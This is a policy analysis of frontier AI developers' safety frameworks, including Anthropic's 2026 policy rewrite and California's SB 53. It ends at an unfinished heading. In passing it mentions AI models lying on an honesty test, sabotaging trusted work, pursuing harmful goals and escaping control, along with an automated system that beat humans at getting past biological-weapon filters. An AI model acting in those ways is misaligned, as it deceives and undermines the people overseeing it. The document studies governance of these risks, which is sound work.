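OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would rate each model before and after adding safeguards. A model able to guide someone who had taken an introductory biology course towards a biological weapon would be rated "high" before safeguards, but OpenAI could still release it if safeguards lowered the rating to "medium". The company said that limiting access to trusted customers might be enough to lower it.

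Anthropic needed its board's approval to change its policy, whereas OpenAI's leaders could change theirs unless the board stepped in. An internal safety group advised OpenAI's leaders, but they could act without it. Neither company needed permission from a government or any other outside body.

Google DeepMind (2024) described its first framework as "exploratory" and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. The framework listed seven dangerous abilities, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One was a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware.

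In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. The companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, so it could satisfy even this commitment by setting lenient ones.

Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024 and rewrote it in 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect that July. OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind issued a second version of its framework in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and a third in September (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025).

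### Where the texts left room

A developer risks little by promising a drastic response if the danger level that triggers it is far away. OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that remained "critical" after safeguards. One way for a model to earn that rating in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the critical thresholds seemed too high, and that the framework relied on OpenAI to honour its spirit.

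Precise thresholds can be lenient too. Besides its limit on restricted requests, xAI committed to deploying a model only if the model lied less than half the time on the honesty test MASK.

Permissive verbs also leave room. OpenAI's main rule was that only models rated "medium" or below "can be deployed", but the same document said the company was "aiming to keep" risk at that level. If OpenAI aimed for medium but released a model rated high, it would break the rule but still have done what the second statement said. In an excerpt METR collected, xAI describes thresholds and procedures it "may utilize", wording that alone doesn't commit the company to using them. Adjectives can have the same effect. In the passage METR quotes, Amazon did not define which safeguards would be "appropriate", and Microsoft explained that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility".

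A promise can also depend on what competitors do, sometimes without mentioning them. If a rival's model already gave terrorists the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not "uniquely enable" an attack. Anthropic ruled out this argument in 2023 by measuring the added risk against what people could do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

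Later versions mention competitors. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules. OpenAI's 2025 revision added a clause, absent from the beta, that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

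### The escape clause METR proposed

METR had suggested an escape clause from the start, because limits might slow down only the careful developers. The clause would let a developer continue past its own limit if it believed that other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and had tried every other way to prevent that risk, including lobbying intensively for regulation.

The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and government authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

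A government must hold an investigation before it can use a trade escape clause. Here the main deterrent is that a company must tell the authorities its product poses an immediate risk of catastrophe, and so risk resignations, lawsuits and perhaps a ban. That should prevent casual use, but no outside body would check whether the company had really exhausted its alternatives.

The clause could also be too burdensome to work. A developer might find it easier to reinterpret a test result or rewrite its policy than to make such an admission, much as governments in the trade model rely on slack when proof is too expensive.

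Anthropic's 2023 clause was narrower. Anthropic envisaged substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help prevent the catastrophe. It would consult governments first and publish its reasons as far as possible. Competition from an ordinary commercial rival would not clearly qualify. If Anthropic decided that such competition had made its limits pointless, it would probably have to rewrite the policy.

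### What independent reviewers measured

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* assesses the first Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks. Its criteria include whether a framework covers the full range of catastrophic risks, states how much risk the developer will accept, defines its thresholds clearly and describes its tests in detail. They also include whether the developer commits in advance to particular safeguards and whether those safeguards would work.

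The review finds both frameworks better than none, but too vague and not cautious enough. Neither company had publicly stated how much risk it would accept. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* suggests how they could quantify that risk. For example, if a company required ASL-4 safeguards for models whose yearly risk before safeguards exceeded 1 in 10,000, it should require ASL-3 safeguards above 1 in a million.

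METR checks which of nine common elements appear in each of the twelve frameworks. All twelve discuss accountability and future updates, but only nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 have all nine elements. Amazon's has eight, xAI's has six, and the one from Cohere, a Canadian developer, has the fewest, four.

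These counts do not measure how strict a framework is. A developer could include all nine elements and set every threshold so high that none would ever affect it.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, tried to grade strength as well. In 2025 it scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and Anthropic's was the highest. SaferAI estimated that a developer could reach 52% just by combining the best practices already in other companies' frameworks.

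A low score shows that a framework falls far short of the reviewer's standard, but not that the developer promised less than it intended, because the reviewer grades only the text. xAI's 50% limit on lying is weak by almost any standard, but xAI reported that Grok 4 lied about 43% of the time on the test used for that limit, so the slack was only about seven percentage points. If another developer had promised the same limit for a model that lied 5% of the time, its text would deserve the same grade, but its slack would be 45 points.

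### Comparing promises with practice

To find under-pledging, we need to compare each promise with what the developer planned or did at the time. A few practices went beyond what the frameworks promised. The Federation of American Scientists notes that ARC Evals tested both Claude and GPT-4 before their release, yet Anthropic's 2023 commitments for ASL-2 models included regular testing but did not require outsiders to take part.

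Google DeepMind published results of dangerous-capability tests on its Gemini models in 2024, although its first framework did not commit it to publishing them. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it published a report on the model's safety testing about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google described the initial release as experimental. An explicit promise to publish results with every release would have made the delay harder to defend. But this doesn't show that Google left the promise out for that reason. It may not have decided how much it would publish.

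There is more evidence of developers promising more than they delivered.

| Who promised | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test models at least every three months | Completed a round of tests three days late, then lengthened the interval to six months |
| OpenAI | Keep a frequently updated scorecard of its models' risks | Released GPT-4o in May 2024 but published its scorecard only in August |
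| xAI | Revise its draft framework within three months | Took six months |
| Seoul signatories | Publish frameworks by February 2025 | 12 of 20 companies had done so by December 2025, on METR's count |

Most of these failures involved deadlines and paperwork, and some were minor. OpenAI's beta framework did not explicitly say that the scorecard would be public, though critics understood it that way. But these were among the easiest promises to keep. Developers who were hedging carefully would have been unlikely to miss dates they had chosen themselves.

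OpenAI also promised that independent auditors would check its scorecard evaluations. In an example later in the same document, it added the condition "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". A cautious company would have put that condition in the promise itself.

Anthropic's central promise is harder to judge because it was meant to exceed practice at the time. In 2023 the company was still preparing its ASL-3 safeguards, and fully restricting who could see its code was still a goal. It expected the safeguards to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, which was roughly right. Twenty months later, in May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

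Anthropic had relaxed the security standard eight days earlier, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the access and skill to steal a model. The company introduced substantial new protections, but to meet a standard it had just made easier. This is the opposite of promising little while planning to do more.

### Why the promises were loose

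The first frameworks were easy to revise, which in the inspection agency model removes the reason to promise less than you intend. OpenAI called its text a "living document" and labelled it a beta, while Anthropic wrote that its policy would "evolve over time". Both companies also stood to gain from a bold promise in late 2023, when governments were deciding whether to trust AI companies. Anthropic drew attention to its pause commitment, which suggests that it valued the credit for making a bold promise.

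Much of the vagueness arose because the science was immature. OpenAI described its own risk thresholds as speculative, and METR warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught real dangers without constant false alarms. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RSPs are pauses done right* criticised how METR had presented its proposal but agreed that writing a good policy was a "hard open problem".

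If this explanation is right, developers should have been more precise about risks that are easier to test. That was true of Anthropic's first policy. The Federation of American Scientists praises the policy's detailed tests for autonomy, which set a 50% pass mark on a list of tasks, but finds the tests for misuse much less well defined. But hedging could produce the same pattern. Anthropic was working on the risk of biological weapons first, so that threshold was the most likely to restrict the company soon, and the company had the most to gain from leaving that threshold vague.

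Legal caution may explain some of the soft verbs, since "aim" is safer than "will" if the FTC might treat a broken promise as deceptive. But OpenAI used "will" freely for audits, safety drills and monthly reports. It used "might" mainly for details it had not settled, such as which security measures a dangerous model would need. That pattern looks more like ordinary uncertainty than systematic legal caution.

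Developers borrowed from one another. ARC Evals helped Anthropic write its policy, and OpenAI's framework has a similar structure to the ARC Evals outline. But the frameworks differed in strictness. OpenAI planned new tests for every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic for every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind for every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, that would mean six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, apart from any they ran for other reasons.

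Companies that published after Seoul had agreed to produce a framework, and some may have made modest promises simply because they had little interest in changing what they did.

The changes developers made between versions are better evidence of hedging than the original wording. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all added clauses about competitors' conduct between October 2024 and April 2025. Immature science does not explain this well, because the tests had improved by then. Developers may have learned that an unconditional promise could leave them behind a less careful rival. But the market had also become more competitive, so each company may have lowered its intentions along with its promises. If internal plans from that period set stricter limits than the published frameworks, they could show that the companies were hedging.

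## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the case for promising less

AI developers keep most of their internal plans secret, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer with a modest framework intends to do something stricter. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is a partial exception, because Holden Karnofsky, who led it, explained what he had wanted to promise and why. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He published a long defence of the new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect. He stressed that the views were his own, not the company's.

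### What version 3.0 changed

Before the rewrite, Anthropic seemed to have promised that it would stop alone if it had to. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this language in version 3.0. It now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

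The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The table summarises both lists as they stood in July, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026).

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
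| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work that people trust it with | Describe the risk and its monitoring in public reports | Make a strong argument that models will not do this |
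| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Finish a list of safety projects and publish reports with outside review | Make strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

The "much stronger security" is roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the think tank RAND for resisting theft by hostile states. Anthropic had previously presented it as something the company would do itself.

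*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the research organisation GovAI's blog, points out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which an escape clause let it lower if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts from more modest safeguards and will add stricter ones if competitors do so too or if it has a clear lead. The EU's climate pledge for 2020 worked similarly. If nobody else joins in, Anthropic's old and new designs can lead to the same conduct, but only the old one would have required Anthropic to announce that it was lowering its standards.

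Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, but it dropped commitments about future models. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of that model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later it removed the threshold, though it had just published a report on the same type of risk from Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do outside the policy.

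Anthropic also took on new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why Anthropic is going ahead. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic describes as public but not binding.

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. In version 3.1 it said it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require a pause, openly acknowledging that it might do more than it had promised. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

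In version 3.3 Anthropic changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Originally a model had to be able to give significant help towards causing far more damage than Covid-19 did. By version 3.4 the damage only had to be comparable to Covid-19, but the model had to be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The lower level of damage makes the threshold easier to reach and the specialist requirement makes it harder, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic tightened or loosened it.

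Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they could not show that it was dangerous either. The American government had little interest in regulation. The safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have avoided this problem by making ASL-4 and ASL-5, the two levels it had left mostly undefined, easy to meet, but decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy. A company interested only in protecting itself might well have chosen the easy definitions, since few people would have noticed a broken promise.

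### Karnofsky's testimony

Karnofsky writes that he always thought of the 2023 policy as a first attempt and was frustrated that many people saw any loosening of it as dishonourable. If he had seen future changes that way, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design at the start.

He may mean that he would have promised less if he had thought it wrong to loosen the commitments, or if he had foreseen that others would think so. Elsewhere in the post he says he did not expect the policies to become so hard to revise, which supports the second reading. Either way, he is describing the same choice as the inspection agency, which lowers its pledge when the penalty for a shortfall goes up.

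This is more direct than anything in the earlier cases. India never explained why it left its 500 gigawatt goal out of its formal climate pledge. The Texas school district did explain itself, but it had held back spending rather than a promise. Karnofsky is talking about how much to promise, and his reason is that the promise is hard to revise. He also worked on both the original idea and its replacement.

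But he didn't do what he describes. In 2023 he expected revision to be fairly easy, and Anthropic promised a great deal, as the model predicts when the penalty is low. He didn't work there at the time, so a more cautious proposal from him might not have changed the result. He was also defending a loosened promise, and readers who accept that stigma produces timid promises will be more inclined to forgive him. He has a financial interest in the outcome too, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

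His later actions are better evidence than his account of what he would have done. By the time he worked on version 3.0, he knew how hard it was to loosen a promise. He writes that the experience made him want fewer commitments whose consequences the company did not fully understand. When he and his colleagues chose goals for the Roadmap, they asked when they might regret each one. He adds that a later version may be tighter if the old problems have mostly gone. The agency also starts low and tightens later when it can raise its pledge but not reduce it.

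Dropping the promise to pause, by contrast, mostly corrected an over-pledge and created only a little slack. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading AI company would stop for long on its own because of a policy like this, and he thinks doing so would usually be a mistake. Removing the promise therefore brought the policy closer to what he expected Anthropic to do. The slack comes from situations in which he thinks stopping alone could be right. He has described them in a private document, but he doesn't trust himself to define them well enough for a binding promise.

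### Outside review

The clearest slack in the new policy is in outside review of the Risk Reports, where Anthropic planned to do more than it promised. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 required an outside review only if Anthropic had significantly redacted a report that dealt with a "highly capable" model. A highly capable model is one that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI. But on the day the policy came out, Karnofsky, one of its main designers, wrote that the company was aiming for regular reviews as soon as possible and that a review of its current report had already begun.

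He mostly cites the risk of getting stuck. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and speak about it in public with great authority. Anthropic would find it hard to answer an unreasonable reviewer without revealing secrets. The company had almost no experience of such reviews, apart from a trial covering one of its four types of risk.

Anthropic might also struggle to find a suitable reviewer. Many of its employees have friends in the small field of AI safety research and could become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to do the work. He thought government agencies would not want to comment publicly on one company's practices. Committing late made Anthropic less likely to be bound to a review that nobody suitable could carry out.

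A variant of the inspection model shows why a company might leave a likely plan out of its commitments. Suppose a company gains 1 by committing to reviews and loses 4 if it has to break the commitment because no suitable reviewer exists. It should commit only if the chance of finding nobody is below 25%. If it puts that chance at 30%, it will still plan for reviews but leave them out of its policy. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is close to Karnofsky's.

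Only some of this slack is hedging. Karnofsky concedes that the threshold is higher than it ideally should be, partly because the team spent its limited time on other things. He also argues that even a distant commitment encourages the company to practise now and shows potential reviewers that there will be work for them. Williams and Freund think a stronger commitment would do this better, because it would give new organisations more reason to form. If they are right, companies that wait for reviewers before promising reviews can prolong the shortage, because few people will set up as reviewers without that promise.

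Anthropic has since promised more. The Trust gained its power to request reviews in April, and by October the company had committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside evaluators usually have, according to Anthropic (2026). This is consistent with the company waiting until it knew more, although outside pressure may have mattered as much. Anthropic also considers it plausible that its models will reach the original threshold as soon as early 2027.

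### Do rigid promises distort risk assessment?

Karnofsky's strongest argument against the old policy is that it made honest assessment harder. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next major thresholds within two years. The policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers once they did, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without halting development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have damaged the company enormously. He believes it would also have achieved little, because rivals would have carried on and the evidence of danger would have been too ambiguous to persuade governments.

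He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. The salespeople in Chile, who faced a penalty for good results, could protect themselves only by selling less. A developer that sets and grades its own tests has an easier option, because it can interpret an unclear result in its own favour.

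Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 gives this argument some support. The company applied those protections as a precaution, and more than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still didn't know whether the risk was high. So when the required response was manageable, it erred on the side of caution. Karnofsky also credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on blocking dangerous uses of Anthropic's models, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. He saw much less urgency about ASL-4, because the goals were so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope for more time.

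On this evidence, the trouble came from promising more than the company could deliver, and a demanding promise it could keep worked well. A cautious party could draw the same lesson even if it didn't fear stigma.

Critics on LessWrong drew a different conclusion. One argued that if what a company would lose by pausing tempts it to play down the danger, it can't be trusted to govern itself, and that removing the commitment to pause leaves it free to release unsafe models. The critic also thought that being unable to measure a risk was a reason for more caution. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and that people in any well-run organisation feel reluctant to admit mistakes.

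The rewrite has probably reduced, but not removed, the temptation to understate risk. A Risk Report that found high danger could still alarm customers and regulators. Anthropic can also justify a release partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from competitors' models, though the board and the Trust must then approve the report. Williams and Freund worried that the old escape clause would encourage the company to understate this added risk, and the new rule gives it a similar incentive.

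In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He concludes that the company has "almost no meaningful commitments" left about releasing models.

### What has become of the Roadmap goals

The Roadmap lets readers compare what Anthropic said it would do with what it did. The table uses Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old goals in their original wording, and covers the period up to 19 October 2026. Anthropic graded all the results itself.

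| Goal | Original deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| List what a highly secure, isolated research network would need | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then broadly achieved |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
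| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check systematically that training follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |

The early success was on a goal in which Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence. Anthropic compared an automated system with members of the public who had competed for rewards by trying to get past its filters for biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The system took a day or two, while the people took weeks or months.

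The goal on Claude's constitution went less well. In July, Anthropic narrowed one part of it, a promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one. The 90 days would now start when Anthropic deployed a model trained on the change. In October it admitted that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routine checks on a sample of its training data, because they had found nothing that other reviews missed. It then retired the goal, 18 days after the deadline, while it reconsidered which alignment goals would be useful.

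Anthropic had said it would try to avoid making goals less ambitious just because it could not carry them out. The company's explanations are consistent with this mild one-way rule. It said it put off the work on isolated networks to concentrate on broader security improvements, and ended the data checks because they weren't finding anything. Outsiders cannot confirm either explanation.

Six of these goals were due by mid-October. Anthropic met four at or close to the original date, one late and one only in part. A company that had padded its targets heavily would probably have done better, and one that had promised far too much would have done worse, but six results are too few to conclude more than that. The inspection model would not predict much caution here anyway, because missing a non-binding goal has few consequences.

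Anthropic leaves itself room in how it words some goals. One is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on how governments could control the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Because either document would meet the goal, the company can hardly miss it. The goal for following up on the data report had the same form, and in May the company met it by announcing that it would not set a new goal.

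Anthropic also stated how confident it was of meeting the original goals. It was "highly confident" of the first two in the table, and met both. Stating its confidence partly solves a problem with the evidence on tariffs and climate pledges, where researchers could see the promises but not the forecasts behind them. If Anthropic began setting mostly goals it was highly confident of meeting, readers would know that it had become more cautious.

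### Should loosening a promise carry a stigma?

Karnofsky, who began pushing for this revision in February 2025, thinks revisions should be somewhat easier, though not effortless. He objects to the presumption that loosening a promise is bad in itself. He argues that people should ask whether a change is a good idea, which would make it hard to change good policies for bad reasons without making every policy hard to change.

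Karnofsky's critics answer that people had relied on the old promise. One wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the policy. An Anthropic researcher, whose earlier comments the critics had quoted, replied that he had been explaining what the policy said, not whether the company might change it. Karnofsky accepted that the complaints were probably partly true, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

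Someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause is in a similar position to the customers the FTC's privacy rule protects. But Anthropic can weaken the promise without that person's consent, so their only protection is the stigma of doing so.

Another commenter compared the promise to nuclear deterrence. A country threatens to retaliate in order to prevent an attack, and the threat works only if others believe the country would retaliate even when doing so no longer helped. On this view, judging each revision on its merits at the time defeats the purpose of committing. Karnofsky answers that some rivals would have seen a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, however firmly it had promised one, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims.

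Any stigma did little obvious commercial harm. Anthropic later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. But investors are probably the people least likely to punish a company for dropping a promise to stop work. The loss of trust was greatest among people who follow AI safety closely, some of whom Anthropic may want to hire.

Judging a change on its merits also takes effort. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came round after studying it, deciding that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. Most people won't compare the old and new versions. It is easier for them to be suspicious of any loosening, much as a tariff ceiling saves governments from judging every tariff increase separately.

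Williams and Freund's main worry about the rest of the industry is that other companies will cite the rewrite to justify weakening their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports or the Roadmap. Karnofsky hopes that they will copy the whole design, and expects outsiders to pressure them by comparing the documents they publish. He admits that nothing in the policy's text requires those documents to be good. If people stop objecting to loosened promises in general, companies that replace a promise to pause with nothing will benefit, along with those that replace it with detailed public reports.

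## Laws that hold AI developers to their own frameworks

Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after California began enforcing AI developers' own safety frameworks. The new law didn't prevent this, because Anthropic had already named a different document as the one California could enforce, and because the law lets developers weaken their frameworks as long as they publish and explain the change.

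Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it on its website and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.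 The model's contribution must involve helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

- following national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and testing models against them
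- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to serious safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes
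- managing risks from the company's own use of its models

This list sets a minimum for what a framework must cover but almost no minimum for how strict it must be. For example, a developer must have thresholds but decides where to set them. It must also describe its approach to outside assessment, but the text does not require such an assessment for any particular model.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing, and the same rule applies whether the change tightens or loosens the framework. By contrast, a WTO member that weakens a commitment by raising a tariff ceiling usually has to compensate its trading partners.

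A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, and the law doesn't define how to count violations. Even the smallest company covered takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue.

Other parts of the law make violations easier to notice. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and what else it did to follow its framework. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. Companies that missed their emissions targets often escaped notice because they controlled what the public learned, and these rules should make that harder for AI developers in California.

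### What the hedging model predicts

The fine alone is too small to make a rich company cautious, and in the inspection agency model a small penalty leads to bold promises. But a lawsuit could expose internal documents or alarm customers, which could hurt the developer much more than the fine.

Permission to amend should encourage bolder promises, because a developer that expects to fall short can change its framework first. But this helps only if it sees the problem coming and can loosen the promise cheaply. Take the agency that earns a credit of 1 for each inspection it pledges, pays 4 for each one it misses, and therefore pledges 70. Suppose it foresees three-quarters of its shortfalls in time to lower the pledge, and that lowering it costs *r* in reputation for each inspection removed. The average cost of an inspection it pledged but cannot deliver is then

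0.75·r + 0.25·4

If *r* is 1, this comes to 1.75 and the agency pledges about 83 inspections. If *r* is 3, it comes to 3.25 and the agency pledges about 72, hardly more than if it could not amend the pledge at all.

The legal right to loosen a framework is therefore of little use to a developer if loosening it carries the stigma that Karnofsky described. SB 53 could increase or reduce that stigma. The published justification gives critics something to attack, but an official procedure may make revisions seem more normal.

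The model also implies that developers will hedge most on promises they could break before they have time to change them. A company that realises months ahead that its security won't be ready can rewrite its policy, but one that discovers after a release that its staff skipped a test has already broken its promise. Lawyers should therefore worry most about deadlines, testing procedures and words such as "every model", which a company can violate by accident. A promise to pause development should worry them less, even though it costs much more to keep, because the company would normally have time to withdraw it.

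The law sets the ten topics but leaves the content to developers, so a cautious company would cover every topic and commit to little on each.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them. One commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that this gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. Others replied that the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and that companies have to publish frameworks and risk summaries, so they can't stay silent. The first commenter answered that companies could still say less in interviews and blog posts, where they don't have to discuss risk. The law therefore sets a minimum for formal disclosure but may discourage candour elsewhere.

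### Anthropic's legal and voluntary policies

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It called this document the Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary one. Anthropic said the voluntary policy would reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

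A company with two documents can promise different amounts to different audiences. Suppose the inspection agency prints a brochure for the public and signs a legal undertaking. Each inspection promised in the brochure earns a credit of 1, and each one missed brings a penalty of 1.6 in embarrassment. Few people read the undertaking, so a promised inspection earns only 0.25 there, while a missed one brings a penalty of 2. The agency promises 85 inspections in the brochure and 65 in the undertaking. Most of the difference comes from the smaller credit, since with a credit of 1 the agency would promise 80 in the undertaking. A modest fine can therefore lead a company to write a very cautious legal document if it gets its public credit from another one.

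Anthropic wrote both documents about the same models, so they offer an unusual chance to look for this. The table compares the risks they cover, using a summary that Anthropic updated in July 2026 and the review by Williams and Freund.

| Risk | Legal framework | Voluntary policy since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
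| Cyberattacks | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by AI models | Covered, along with loss of control | Covered in high-stakes settings |
| Harmful manipulation of people | Covered | Not covered |
| Automated research and development | Not listed as a separate risk | Covered |

By this measure, the legal document is broader than the voluntary policy. If Anthropic had wanted to minimize its enforceable promises, it probably would not have extended them to risks it was about to drop from the voluntary policy.

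The differences largely follow the law. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks, so a compliance document has to cover them. The definition doesn't include manipulation, and Anthropic didn't mention it when it announced the framework in December. Anthropic had added manipulation by July, probably because the European Union's code for advanced AI includes it.

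A framework can cover many risks without promising strict safeguards. It could discuss nuclear weapons at length and promise almost nothing about them, so the list of risks can't show whether Anthropic commits to less in law on the subjects both documents cover.

The voluntary policy's main addition is its Risk Reports. Williams and Freund note that these contain broadly the same information that SB 53 makes developers send to the state about their internal use of models. The state keeps those submissions confidential, whereas Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports and may have outsiders review them. The voluntary policy therefore goes further than the law mainly by letting more people read the assessment.

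When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill's requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. In this respect the bill resembles the early acid rain treaty, whose terms several countries had met almost as soon as they signed it. In its December announcement, Anthropic cited a further benefit, that developers could no longer abandon these practices "quietly". Developers can still abandon particular commitments openly.

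For a while, Anthropic seems to have been unusual in keeping two documents. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* includes a March 2026 copy of METR's list of company policies, which lists a separate compliance framework for Anthropic but only one current framework each for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI published a second document in May, three months after critics accused it of breaking the first.

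### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

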